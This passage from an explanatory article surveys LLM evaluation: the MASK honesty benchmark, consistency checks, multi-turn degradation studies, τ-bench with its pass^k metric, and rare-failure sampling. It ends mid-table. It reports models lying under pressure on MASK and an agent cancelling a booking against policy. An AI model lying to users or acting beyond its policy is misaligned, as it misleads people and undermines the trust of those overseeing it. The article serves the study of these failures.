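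The neutral questions also check for random variation. According to Scale Labs' public leaderboard page, *MASK*, the tester asks the main question (for example, whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths) three times. If the answers agree, the tester asks two related questions. If any answers conflict, the program records that the model has no belief about it. But the tester runs the pressured prompt only once, so a model that lies in one reply out of ten will usually seem honest in that scenario.

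In the original tests, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of scenarios, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Ren and colleagues also found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that the benchmark measures something other than knowledge. People who labeled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic results 86.4% of the time, so the automatic results are accurate enough to detect gaps this large but not to rank models a few points apart.

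The best models now lie far less on this test. Four share first place on the leaderboard, with honesty scores from 94.2% to 96.3%, so MASK may be close to saturated. But the score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model did not lie, including those where it avoided the question or had no consistent belief. Scale Labs says these two cases make up roughly 25–35% of responses. A model that answered the neutral questions at random would rarely show a consistent belief that it could then contradict, so it would score nearly 100%. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence that models avoid stating falsehoods than that they tell the truth under pressure.

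Some scenarios also measure obedience. About half of the disinformation prompts, and 15–25% in the other categories, directly ask the model to take a position that it believes is false. A low score could mean that a model readily deceives people or that it writes whatever its user orders, though readers may be misled either way. The count also misses some lies because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, each scenario checks only one statement. In one scenario, the statement is that a church's staff know about rodents in the building, and a model could be truthful about that while lying about something else. The paper considers this less serious when comparing models, since the differences between them will probably still show.

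### Consistently wrong

All these tests can miss errors, because a model can be consistent and wrong. Model A never contradicted itself, yet a fifth of its answers were false. Cohen and colleagues found the same problem in their cross-examinations. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the examiner asked how many it has, the model again said eight and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each, and the model's description fits a cube. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had also given false answers to the follow-up questions.

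Such mistakes can be very stable. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) collected 81 trivia questions that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, still got wrong when asked a second time. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. When the user stated the right answer, the model adopted it in 75–95% of cases, depending on the wording. But the model was poor at telling good information from bad, and plausible wrong answers from the user also changed many of its right ones. A tester who already has the answers should use them to report accuracy alongside consistency.

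Consistency checks are most useful when nobody knows the correct answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) sets out the general method for systems whose decisions are hard to verify, such as chess programs stronger than any person and models that forecast future events. The tester chooses related inputs whose correct outputs must follow a known rule. If the model's outputs break that rule, at least one is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which.

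For example, a model might give a 40% chance that a certain treaty will be signed by the end of 2028 and a 30% chance that it will be signed by the end of 2030. Any signing by the first date is also a signing by the second, so the second probability can't be lower. The tester knows immediately that at least one forecast is wrong. Checking the forecasts against events would take years, and the outcome for a single treaty would be weak evidence of whether 40% was a good estimate.

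The same reasoning puts a lower limit on a model's error rate. Every contradictory pair contains at least one wrong answer, so if 32% of the pairs are contradictory, at least 16% of all the answers are wrong. For Model B, this limit is close to the true error rate of 20%. Model A has the same error rate, but its limit is zero. Frequent contradictions therefore prove that a model is unreliable, but a model that rarely contradicts itself may be unreliable too.

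Models can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The 2023 paper notes that averaging several outputs makes a randomized model more consistent, but this doesn't correct errors the model makes every time. A model that gave every event a 50% chance would never break the rule about dates, but its forecasts would be useless. Testers who rely on such checks therefore still need some questions whose answers they can eventually mark right or wrong.

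## Instructions revealed one turn at a time

Testers can test a model in conversation and still mark its answers right or wrong if they take ordinary benchmark questions and change only how the model receives them. A benchmark question normally contains every detail the model needs, whereas people often start with a vague request and add details as they think of them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split benchmark questions into pieces, had a user simulator reveal the pieces one turn at a time, and marked the answers by the benchmarks' own rules. The simulated user only filled in the rest of the request and did not challenge the model's answers. All 15 models in the study did much worse than when they received the whole question at the start, even though they had the same information by the end.

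### Splitting the question and playing the user

One of the questions comes from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Jay is getting ready for a snowball fight with his sister. He can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to end up with 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues split this problem into five pieces. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready. The others are that he will be fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. The first piece always states the overall aim, and the rest make sense in any order. A model that has received every piece except the one about melting might answer three hours, which is reasonable, but it has to change that answer when the last piece arrives.

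To prepare the questions, the researchers had a language model split each one into pieces and reword them. They then ran trials with the original question and with two prompts that joined the pieces, one in order and one shuffled. They discarded a question if either joined version scored less than 80% of the original's score, and checked and edited the remaining questions by hand.

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, simulates the user. It has all the pieces of the instruction and the conversation so far. After each reply from the model being tested, it chooses the piece that fits best and rewords it to fit the conversation. If the reply is a question about how many snowballs Jay needs, for example, the simulator can reveal that he wants 60. It is supposed to reveal at most one piece per turn. GPT-4o-mini also sorts the tested model's replies into seven types, such as a clarifying question,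 a refusal or an attempt at an answer. For an attempt, the software extracts the answer and the benchmark's usual grader marks it.

Nobody tells the model that more information is coming. The conversation ends when the model gives a right answer or the pieces run out, and the model gets credit for its best attempt. This means it can have five tries at Jay's problem, but only one when it gets the whole question at once.

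### Five ways to give the same information

Laban and colleagues call a conversation like this sharded, and they compared it with four other conditions. In the full condition, the model gets the original question, which shows whether it can do the task. In the concatenated condition, it gets all the pieces as a bulleted list in one prompt. If splitting the question had lost information or made the wording confusing, scores would fall here too.

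The recap condition adds one more turn to a sharded conversation. Laban and colleagues explain in the final version of their paper (2026) that this turn tells the model its earlier answers were wrong and lists every piece again. If models failed only because the details were scattered over several messages, the list should solve the problem. In the snowball condition, each message repeats all the earlier pieces along with the new one. This tests whether models fail because they have to remember the earlier pieces.

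They tried all five conditions with two models on four tasks, with these average scores:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| Concatenated | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Sharded | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Recap | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| Snowball | 61.8% | 65.3% |

Scores in the concatenated condition are close to those in the full condition, so the rewording can't explain the loss in the sharded condition. The filter made a large gap between the concatenated and full scores unlikely, but the sharded scores fall by much more than the filter would have allowed.

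The recap result is the best evidence about the cause. By the last turn, GPT-4o had the same list of pieces as in the concatenated condition, but it scored 14 points lower. The main difference was the earlier conversation, which itself seems to have lowered the score. A recap is hard to use in practice because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. Repeating the pieces at every turn is more practical, but it recovered only 31% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 18% of GPT-4o's.

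### A loss of 25 points, or 39%

The main experiment compared the full, concatenated and sharded conditions for 15 models, from a small version of Llama to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used about 100 questions for each of six tasks and ran every combination ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The table gives each task's average across the models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
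|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Writing database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Writing commands for other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School mathematics | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captions for tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries of many documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Two of the models could not handle the long summary task, which leaves 88 combinations of model and task. Sharding lowered the score in 87 of them.

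Laban and colleagues report an average drop of 39% in their abstract, but their introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%. That is a loss of 25 points, or only 28% of the original score. The 39% is an average of relative losses. For each model and task, the researchers divided the sharded score by the full score, and on average the models kept 61% of their full score.

The introduction's levels of 90% and 65% are harder to explain, because the averages across all six tasks in the results are about 66% and 39%. That is a fall of roughly 26 points, or 40%, so both figures for the size of the loss are about right. On the four tasks with pass-or-fail marking, the average fell from 84% to 49%.

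### Aptitude and unreliability

The ten runs of each question also show how much a model's results vary. Laban and colleagues define two measures for each question:

*Aptitude* = the 90th percentile of the scores

*Unreliability* = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

Suppose a model summarizes the same documents in ten sharded conversations and scores 30, 30, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80, 80, 95 and 95. Its average is 65. Its aptitude is the 90th percentile, 95, and its unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, 95 − 30 = 65. If the same model, given the full instruction at once, had a 90th percentile of 95 and a 10th of 85, splitting the instruction would have left its aptitude unchanged and raised its unreliability from 10 to 65.

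The real results were mostly similar. Average aptitude fell from 76 to 65, a loss of about 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, from 24 to 50. This means the 90th percentile fell by 12 points and the 10th percentile by 38. Laban and colleagues conclude that unreliability accounts for most of the loss.

The small loss of aptitude means only that models could still solve most of the problems occasionally, not that they had kept most of their ability. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, every run scores either 0 or 100, so with ten runs, a question that the model gets right anywhere from two to eight times has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model solved a problem ten times out of ten with the full question and only three times out of ten in conversation, its aptitude would not change. A measure such as pass^k, which requires success on every attempt, would show a much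 larger loss.

Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. With the full question, going from temperature 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations, lowering the temperature of both GPT-4o and the simulator from 1 to 0 cut it only from 41.0 to 29.7. Outputs still vary slightly at temperature 0, and a different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

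### Why models get lost

Laban and colleagues' main explanation is that models answer too soon and then rely too much on what they have already said. A model that has not yet been told that some snowballs melt assumes that none do. Its wrong answer then becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next one.

On the programming and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9% when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of a conversation, compared with 64.4% when it first did so in the last fifth. The other tasks couldn't be compared this way because the models nearly always answered at once.

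Part of that gap may be an artifact. A conversation ends as soon as the model is right, so if the researchers measured progress by the turns that took place, a correct first attempt would always count as late. Some questions may also be both harder and more likely to prompt an early guess.

The evidence that models rely on their earlier answers is more convincing. Their last attempts were 20–300% longer than their answers to the full questions, as if they had kept adding to old answers instead of starting again. Even the correct programs were longer, averaging 850 characters compared with 668. This difference probably understates the effect, since the questions that models still got right in conversation were presumably easier ones with shorter solutions.

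On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10–50% higher than those with the longest. This comparison is better controlled because it uses conversations that the same model had about the same question. But a long reply might also be a sign that the model was already confused. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the other models' replies, and their scores dropped about as much in conversation as the other models' scores did.

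In a seventh task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten-sentence German documents. They did about as well when they received two sentences per turn as when they got the whole document at once, so having several turns is not enough to confuse a model. The difficulty seems to come when new information requires the model to revise what it has already written. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer to Jay's problem.

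### The simulator's mistakes and the missing corrections

Scores would also fall if the simulator left out information or the software misread the answers. To check, Laban and colleagues inspected 200 sharded conversations from the four pass-or-fail tasks. The simulator revealed exactly one piece in 96.0% of its messages. The software identified the type of reply correctly 95.2% of the time and extracted answers correctly 97.0% of the time. Many of these errors didn't affect the outcome, and the researchers judged 97.8% of the conversations valid. Even if every invalid conversation had turned a right answer into a wrong one, that would explain only about 2 of the 35 points lost on these tasks.

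It is harder to show that the conversations are realistic. Few people reveal a request in the smallest possible pieces, so the researchers took 31 questions that split into eight pieces and made versions of each with one to eight pieces. Splitting the questions into two pieces was enough to cause a serious loss, raising GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49 and lowering its aptitude from 100 to 87. The researchers say that the number of pieces makes little difference after that, but GPT-4o's unreliability continued to rise, reaching 71 with eight pieces. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability changed less consistently, from 32 with one piece to 45 with two and 56 with eight.

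In the final version of the paper, Laban and colleagues point out that questions with eight pieces are more complicated than most of theirs, which have three to five. The experiment is good evidence that models do worse on complicated requests when a user splits them in two, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of simple ones.

They also think their results probably understate the problem in real conversations, where users misunderstand things, change the subject or never supply some of the details. However, real users can also say that an answer is wrong, which the simulator rarely did. A user who objected to the three-hour answer to Jay's problem might get the model to correct it. It is unclear which of these differences matters more. The final version of the paper describes the experiment as a stress test rather than a measurement of what happens to real users.

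In April 2026 the paper won an outstanding paper award at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, acknowledge concerns that the models it tested are old, but consider its conclusions still relevant to the latest models. Later experiments only partly support this view.

### A replication and a rival explanation

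In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the sharded test with newer models on the four pass-or-fail tasks. They revealed the pieces in a more logical order, which should have made the conversations easier to follow. GPT-5.2's score still fell from over 90% to 48.5%, below GPT-4o-mini's 53.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

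They dispute the explanation, though. They think the models have misunderstood what the user means, rather than lost the ability to do the tasks. Developers train models to be helpful, so it makes sense for a model to guess at missing details instead of asking about each one. When the user then supplies another detail without objecting to the guess, the model treats this as approval.

To test this idea, Liu and colleagues added a second language model, called a mediator, that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the original model to answer. The mediator follows a few rules that another model produced by comparing failed conversations with the corresponding full questions. Adding the mediator raised the three models' average scores by 20 to 24 points, and GPT-5.2 reached 72.6%. For GPT-4o-mini, a system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation added only 3 points,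 so forgetting does not seem to be the main problem.

The mediator's success also fits the explanation that Laban and colleagues gave. One of the mediator's rules was to collect details only from the user's messages, not the assistant's replies, which would help a model that relied too much on its own earlier answers. The two explanations are similar, since a model that mistakes silence for approval will also keep building on its guess.

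Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that larger models and better training alone can't solve the problem, because users leave out information the model needs. That may be true of some real conversations. But in a sharded conversation, the model has all the details by the last turn, and the mediator recovers much of the loss from the same transcript. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also reports that training can largely close the gap. It describes training five models to hold off answering in the early turns, then answer as they would have answered the full question. The test had only about 100 questions per task, but the result held for all five models.

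### When the request itself changes

People also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested nine models on conversations in which the user revealed new details, revised old ones or switched to a related task. They built each conversation backward from a benchmark question, so the request in the last turn matched the original and the usual grader could mark the answer. For example, if the original question asked for a restaurant in Brooklyn, the user might first ask for one in New York. The table shows GPT-5.5's scores when each kind of change happened twice.

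| Changes during the conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one full prompt) | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| New details | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Revised details | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Switched tasks | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

In Tack and colleagues' test, revealing new details lowered GPT-5.5's mathematics score by only 3 points and GPT-5.1's by only 1. The problems came from GSM8K, on which Liu and colleagues had found a 25-point loss for GPT-5.2 a few months earlier. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. Tack and colleagues revealed only two further details, and their scripted user introduced them with phrases that acknowledged an omission. Such phrases indicate that the model's information about the task was incomplete, which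 Liu and colleagues think models fail to notice. The models' reasoning settings may also have differed. How much current models' scores fall when details arrive gradually therefore seems to depend heavily on how the user reveals them.

Some of the programming results reflect the test more than the models. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all fell to 0% when the conversation included all three kinds of change. Tack and colleagues explain that several models, including GPT-5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn. They had raised the limit to 200 for two other models that often reached it. The test also had only 50 programming tasks, so GPT-5.5's fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three tasks.

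Turning an old mathematics benchmark into a conversation made it harder without making it much better at ranking the best models. With full prompts, the nine models all scored between 95.5% and 99.0%. With all three kinds of change, they scored between 73.5% and 83.0%, which leaves much more room for improvement. But the first- and fifth-ranked models were still only 3.5 points apart, less than one standard error on 200 questions.

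Models also have trouble acting on a changed request even when it is restated in full. Tack and colleagues restated the complete current request to GPT-5.5 at every turn of the database conversations with task switches. Its score rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single prompt. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) similarly found that supplying the true final request helped eight models but did not restore their single-prompt performance. Both results agree with the original recap experiment. Old requests and answers seem to interfere with a model's work even when it is given the current request.

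### Conversations of fifty turns

Most of these conversations last fewer than ten turns, but those in *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) continue until the model fails repeatedly, by default three times in a row. A simulated user adds, changes and removes instructions, such as limits on length or format, and moves between topics. GPT-5 lasted an average of 19.3 turns and followed every instruction in 14.1 of them. Gemini 3.0 Pro lasted an average of 16.4 turns and followed every instruction in 11.4.

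This design has no fixed maximum score, so stronger models can keep outscoring weaker ones by lasting more turns. That makes it a more promising answer to saturation than splitting old questions. However, its percentages are harder to compare, because stronger models face later turns that weaker ones never reach.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models gradually stop following instructions in conversations of exactly 50 turns. It covered ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. With one instruction throughout, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. With three instructions from the start, it fell by 38%, and when the user introduced the three one at a time, it fell by 63%.

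The last figure is partly due to an easier start, since the model has only one instruction to follow in the first turn. But once all three instructions were in force, accuracy was also lower than when the user had given them together. Laban and colleagues found the same disadvantage in a very different kind of task. Replacing an old instruction with a new one brought accuracy back to its original level, though it then fell faster than before. Models handled a new instruction well even late in a conversation, so the conversation's length can't be the whole problem.

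Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best of the 11 models, but its accuracy still fell by up to 12% with a single instruction and by 40% when instructions accumulated. It is a small, cheap model, so larger ones may do better.

The strongest models still fail often when a tester picks hard enough conversations. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 209 tasks in Chinese, each 12 to 76 turns long and based on mistakes that a real chatbot had made. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers that are easy to grow at home. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so a model that recommends them fails even if its other suggestions are good. GPT-5.5 came first among 22 model configurations but met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses.

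That figure is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 fails its users. Ye and colleagues chose the tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because they were difficult for models, and some tasks have more than a hundred separate requirements. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since GPT-5.5.

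## Repeating the same task: τ-bench and pass^k

A model can get full marks on Laban and colleagues' measure of aptitude for a question it answers correctly in only two conversations out of ten. That measure is poorly suited to an agent that changes airline bookings, because each customer has only one conversation with it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for customer-service agents and a much stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task.

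### A customer, a policy and a database

The original benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer, using a short description of what the customer wants. The agent can't see this description, so it has to learn what the customer wants by talking to them. The agent has software tools for looking up and changing records, and it must follow a written policy.

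In one airline task, the customer asks to cancel a basic economy booking made more than 24 hours ago without insurance. Under the policy, the agent should refuse. In another task, the customer asks to downgrade five business-class bookings and wants to know how much this will save.

A program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The agent gets no credit unless both checks succeed. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a results page from a company that passes requests on to many models, describes a run in which GPT-4o mini made all five downgrades correctly but scored zero because it then told the customer that the saving was $14,965 instead of $23,553.

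Automatic grading makes it easy to run each task many times, but it misses some bad behavior. For example, an agent that refused every request would pass the cancellation task.

### At least one success, or no failures

In one run of that cancellation task, GPT-4o mini correctly refused. In another, it canceled the booking and promised a $208 refund. Such mixed results can be summarized by pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or by pass^k, the probability that all of them do. When *k* is 1, both equal the average success rate. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

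To estimate them, a tester runs each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. For each task,

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The tester then averages the results over all the tasks. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. C(*c*, *k*) is the number of those choices with only successes, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number with only failures. If an agent succeeds in eight runs out of ten, 56 of the 120 possible choices of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 46.7%. Only two runs failed, so every choice of three includes a success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

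Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* would be simpler, but would give too high a result on average. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, the true chance of two successes in a row is 25%. When a tester runs the task four times, the square of the observed rate averages 31%, while the counting formula averages exactly 25%.

Two agents with the same average can have very different results:

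| Agent | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B: solves every task with probability 0.8 | 80% | over 99.99% | 17% |

Agent B's pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 17%. Most real agents fall between the two. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so has a 42% chance of passing three trials in a row. That calculation applies to a single task. On a whole benchmark, an agent that averages 75% can have a pass^3 anywhere from 42% to 75%, depending on how its failures are spread across the tasks.

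Pass^k also mixes consistency with ability, since an agent that averages 40% can't have a pass^k above 40%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, therefore divides pass^k by the average success rate. This gives the chance that an agent, having solved a task once, will solve it again in all of the next *k* − 1 attempts. For eight attempts, it is 100% for Agent A and 21% for Agent B.

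### Scores since 2024

In the original tests, GPT-4o solved an average of 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%, so if it had tried each task eight times, it would typically have failed at least once on more than three quarters of them. If the tasks had all been equally hard for it, an average of 61% would have meant a pass^8 of about 2%, so it must have solved some of them reliably.

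*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for phones, in which the customer also has to act. The simulated customer has a simulated phone, and the agent might have to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode. The grader then checks the state of the phone, such as whether it has service again. When the agents controlled the phone themselves, without a customer, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points higher and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Much of the difficulty was therefore in guiding the customer.

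Barres and colleagues ran each task four times. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about half of the telephone tasks and about half of the airline tasks, but its pass^k fell faster on the telephone tasks as *k* increased, a difference the averages alone would not show.

Average scores have since risen a lot. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which collects developers' own results, lists a top score of 99.3% on the telephone tasks, for Claude Opus 4.6. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.1 ranks first with 80.0% in OpenRouter's November 2026 measurements, but the top 28 entries are within four points of each other. In March 2026, Sierra, which created the benchmark, added banking tasks in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the best model at launch solved about 25% of these tasks. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*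 with 51.3%, and two other models are less than a point behind.

OpenRouter and Artificial Analysis rank models by average success, not pass^k. *E-Bench* (2026), another test of agents that use tools, reports both measures for recent models, with three runs of each task. The leader, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.8%. It solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once and 58.8% every time, so its result changed from run to run on about 29% of the tasks. GPT-5.5's result changed on about 25%.

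In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 26 airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant. Accuracy improved much more than reliability over that period. The models still often failed tasks they had solved in another run, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it.

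Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task that the agent always solves or never solves scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. However, a weak model can also score high by failing the same tasks every time, and most people wouldn't call such a model reliable.

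Pass^k spreads out scores near the top, but this doesn't remedy saturation. If one agent solves every task with probability 0.98 and another with probability 0.99, their pass^8 scores are 85% and 92%, a gap of seven points instead of one. The error in the estimates also grows about sevenfold, so the same runs don't rank the two agents any more reliably. Pass^k does add information about whether the remaining failures are concentrated in a few tasks.

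### Three requests in one conversation

An agent can also fail because a customer asks for more than one thing. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 conversations with three requests each. The first request is deliberately vague, such as a question about when the "big game" is. The agent has to ask which sport, team and month the user means, then find the answer with its tools. A user simulator then makes two more requests that build on the conversation.

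Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fulfilling 69.6% of the requests and all three in 39.8% of the conversations. If its successes had been independent, it would have fulfilled all three in about 34%. Like pass^k, the stricter score requires success every time, but on three different requests in one conversation rather than on repeated attempts at the same task. Each model had only one conversation per problem, so the results don't show whether it would fail at the same point again.

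All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the opening request. Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening request, 65.4% on the first follow-up and 68.6% on the second. This looks like further evidence that models struggle as a conversation develops, but the grader may have caused part of the drop. The grader is a language model that is given only the part of the conversation about the current request, so when an agent correctly reuses something it looked up earlier, the grader may treat that information as invented. Gholami and colleagues have not measured how much this affects the scores.

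They also had the grader rate the quality of each conversation, including its relevance and efficiency. GPT-5.4-mini got the best overall rating but had the second-lowest success rate, 56.3%. This is a good reason to grade agents on what they accomplish, as τ-bench does, even though its database check is crude.

### When one success is enough

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can check the outputs and keep the best. For example, a programmer can ask for ten versions of a function, run the tests on all of them and use one that passes. If the check were perfect, Agent B would be better than Agent A for this purpose, because at least one of its eight attempts would almost always succeed. Pass@k is too optimistic when the check is poor, because the user may keep a wrong answer.

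A customer-service agent can't work this way, because each attempt may cancel a real booking or refund money. Anthropic recommends pass^k for such agents. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish between assistants, whose work a person reviews, and agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably might be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting alone.

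The average is still most useful for predicting how many customers will have a bad experience. If 1,000 customers bring requests like those in the test, Agents A and B will each fail about 200 of them. But the company could send the requests that Agent A always gets wrong to human staff, which it couldn't do with Agent B's unpredictable failures. Pass^k is therefore most useful for deciding how much of the work to automate.

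Neither number shows which tasks changed after an update. If a new version fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others, pass^k can stay the same. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds statistical tests that compare repeated runs task by task.

The number of runs a tester needs also depends on the measure. *VitaBench* (2025) reports that averaging four runs instead of using one cut the mean squared error of the score by 77.5%, and that going to eight added little. Most of that reduction comes from averaging itself, since four independent runs would cut the error by 75% for any agent. The result applies only to the average score, and estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs of each task. An agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts still has a pass^8 of 99.2%, so finding such rare failures takes far more than eight runs.

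### Failures that are not the agent's fault

Pass^k is calculated as if the agent faced the same task each time, but the simulated customer also varies. People who checked conversations for Barres and colleagues found that a mistake by the simulator had made the task impossible in 12% of the shop conversations. If such mistakes occurred at random, a perfect agent would have an average success rate of 88% and a pass^8 of only 36%.

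Agents seem to have caused most of the failures. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed conversations and traced only four to faulty instructions for the customer. *τ-Voice*, a version of the benchmark with spoken conversations, attributes 79–90% of failures to the agent. But failures the agent did not cause matter more as agents improve. A simulator that ruins 1% of conversations is a minor problem when an agent fails 40% of the time, but it could account for most of the failures when an agent fails only 1.5% of the time.

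Some variation in the simulated customer is a fair part of the test, because real customers also word things differently and mention details in a different order, and an agent that can't cope with this is unreliable. The variation is misleading when the simulator contradicts its instructions or ends the conversation too early. Using the same simulator for every agent, as OpenRouter does, makes comparisons fairer but doesn't prevent these mistakes or make the simulator realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people.

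Faulty tasks were an even bigger problem. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton's results page *Benchmark*, some answer keys required the agent to make flight cancellations that the policy did not allow, and some tasks involved dates that had already passed.

If a task is impossible, the agent fails it every time, which lowers the average and pass^k by the same number of points. The agent looks less capable, but the gap between the two scores doesn't change. An ambiguous task is more misleading because it makes the agent look inconsistent. If the agent guesses the intended meaning half the time, the task adds half a success to the average but almost nothing to pass^8.

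Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with those on the 26 sound ones. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy in every case, but it did not reliably improve consistency. Although 26 tasks is a small set, this is fairly good evidence that faulty tasks are not the main cause of the inconsistency.

Repeated runs can also help testers find faults in a test. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, the cause is more likely to be a broken task than an incapable model. Mixed results are harder to interpret, and someone has to read the transcripts. In one airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a policy loophole that gave the customer a better result than the answer key did, and the grader marked it as a failure.

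## Ten thousand answers to the same prompt

Some serious mistakes are far too rare to show up in eight runs of a task. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous drug dose in one of every 10,000 answers to a certain prompt. A tester who collects one answer will almost certainly see a safe dose. If the answer is dangerous, the tester can't tell whether the model makes this mistake every time or almost never. Yet if users send the prompt a million times, about 100 answers will recommend the dangerous dose.

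### How many answers it takes

The failure probability of a prompt, *p*, is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the failure in question. An answer is free of the failure with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent answers are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a tester who collects 10,000 answers has only a 63% chance of seeing the failure. To raise that to 95%, the chance of missing the failure in all *n* answers, (1 − *p*)^*n*, has to fall to 5%. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to exp(−*np*), which reaches 5% when *np* is about 3. The tester therefore needs about 3/*p* answers, or 30,000.

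A tester who sees no failures can use the same equation to find the highest plausible *p*. This is the value at which *n* answers would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials. The approximation is known in drug safety as the "rule of 3", and it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *p* could be as high as 95% after one harmless answer, and still as high as 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 answers without a failure.

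Measuring the rate takes many more answers than seeing one failure does. The expected number of failures is *np*, and the actual number typically differs from it by about √(*np*), so the relative error is about 1/√(*np*). The table shows all of these for a *p* of 1 in 10,000.

| Answers | Chance of at least one failure | Highest plausible *p* if none fail | Relative error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
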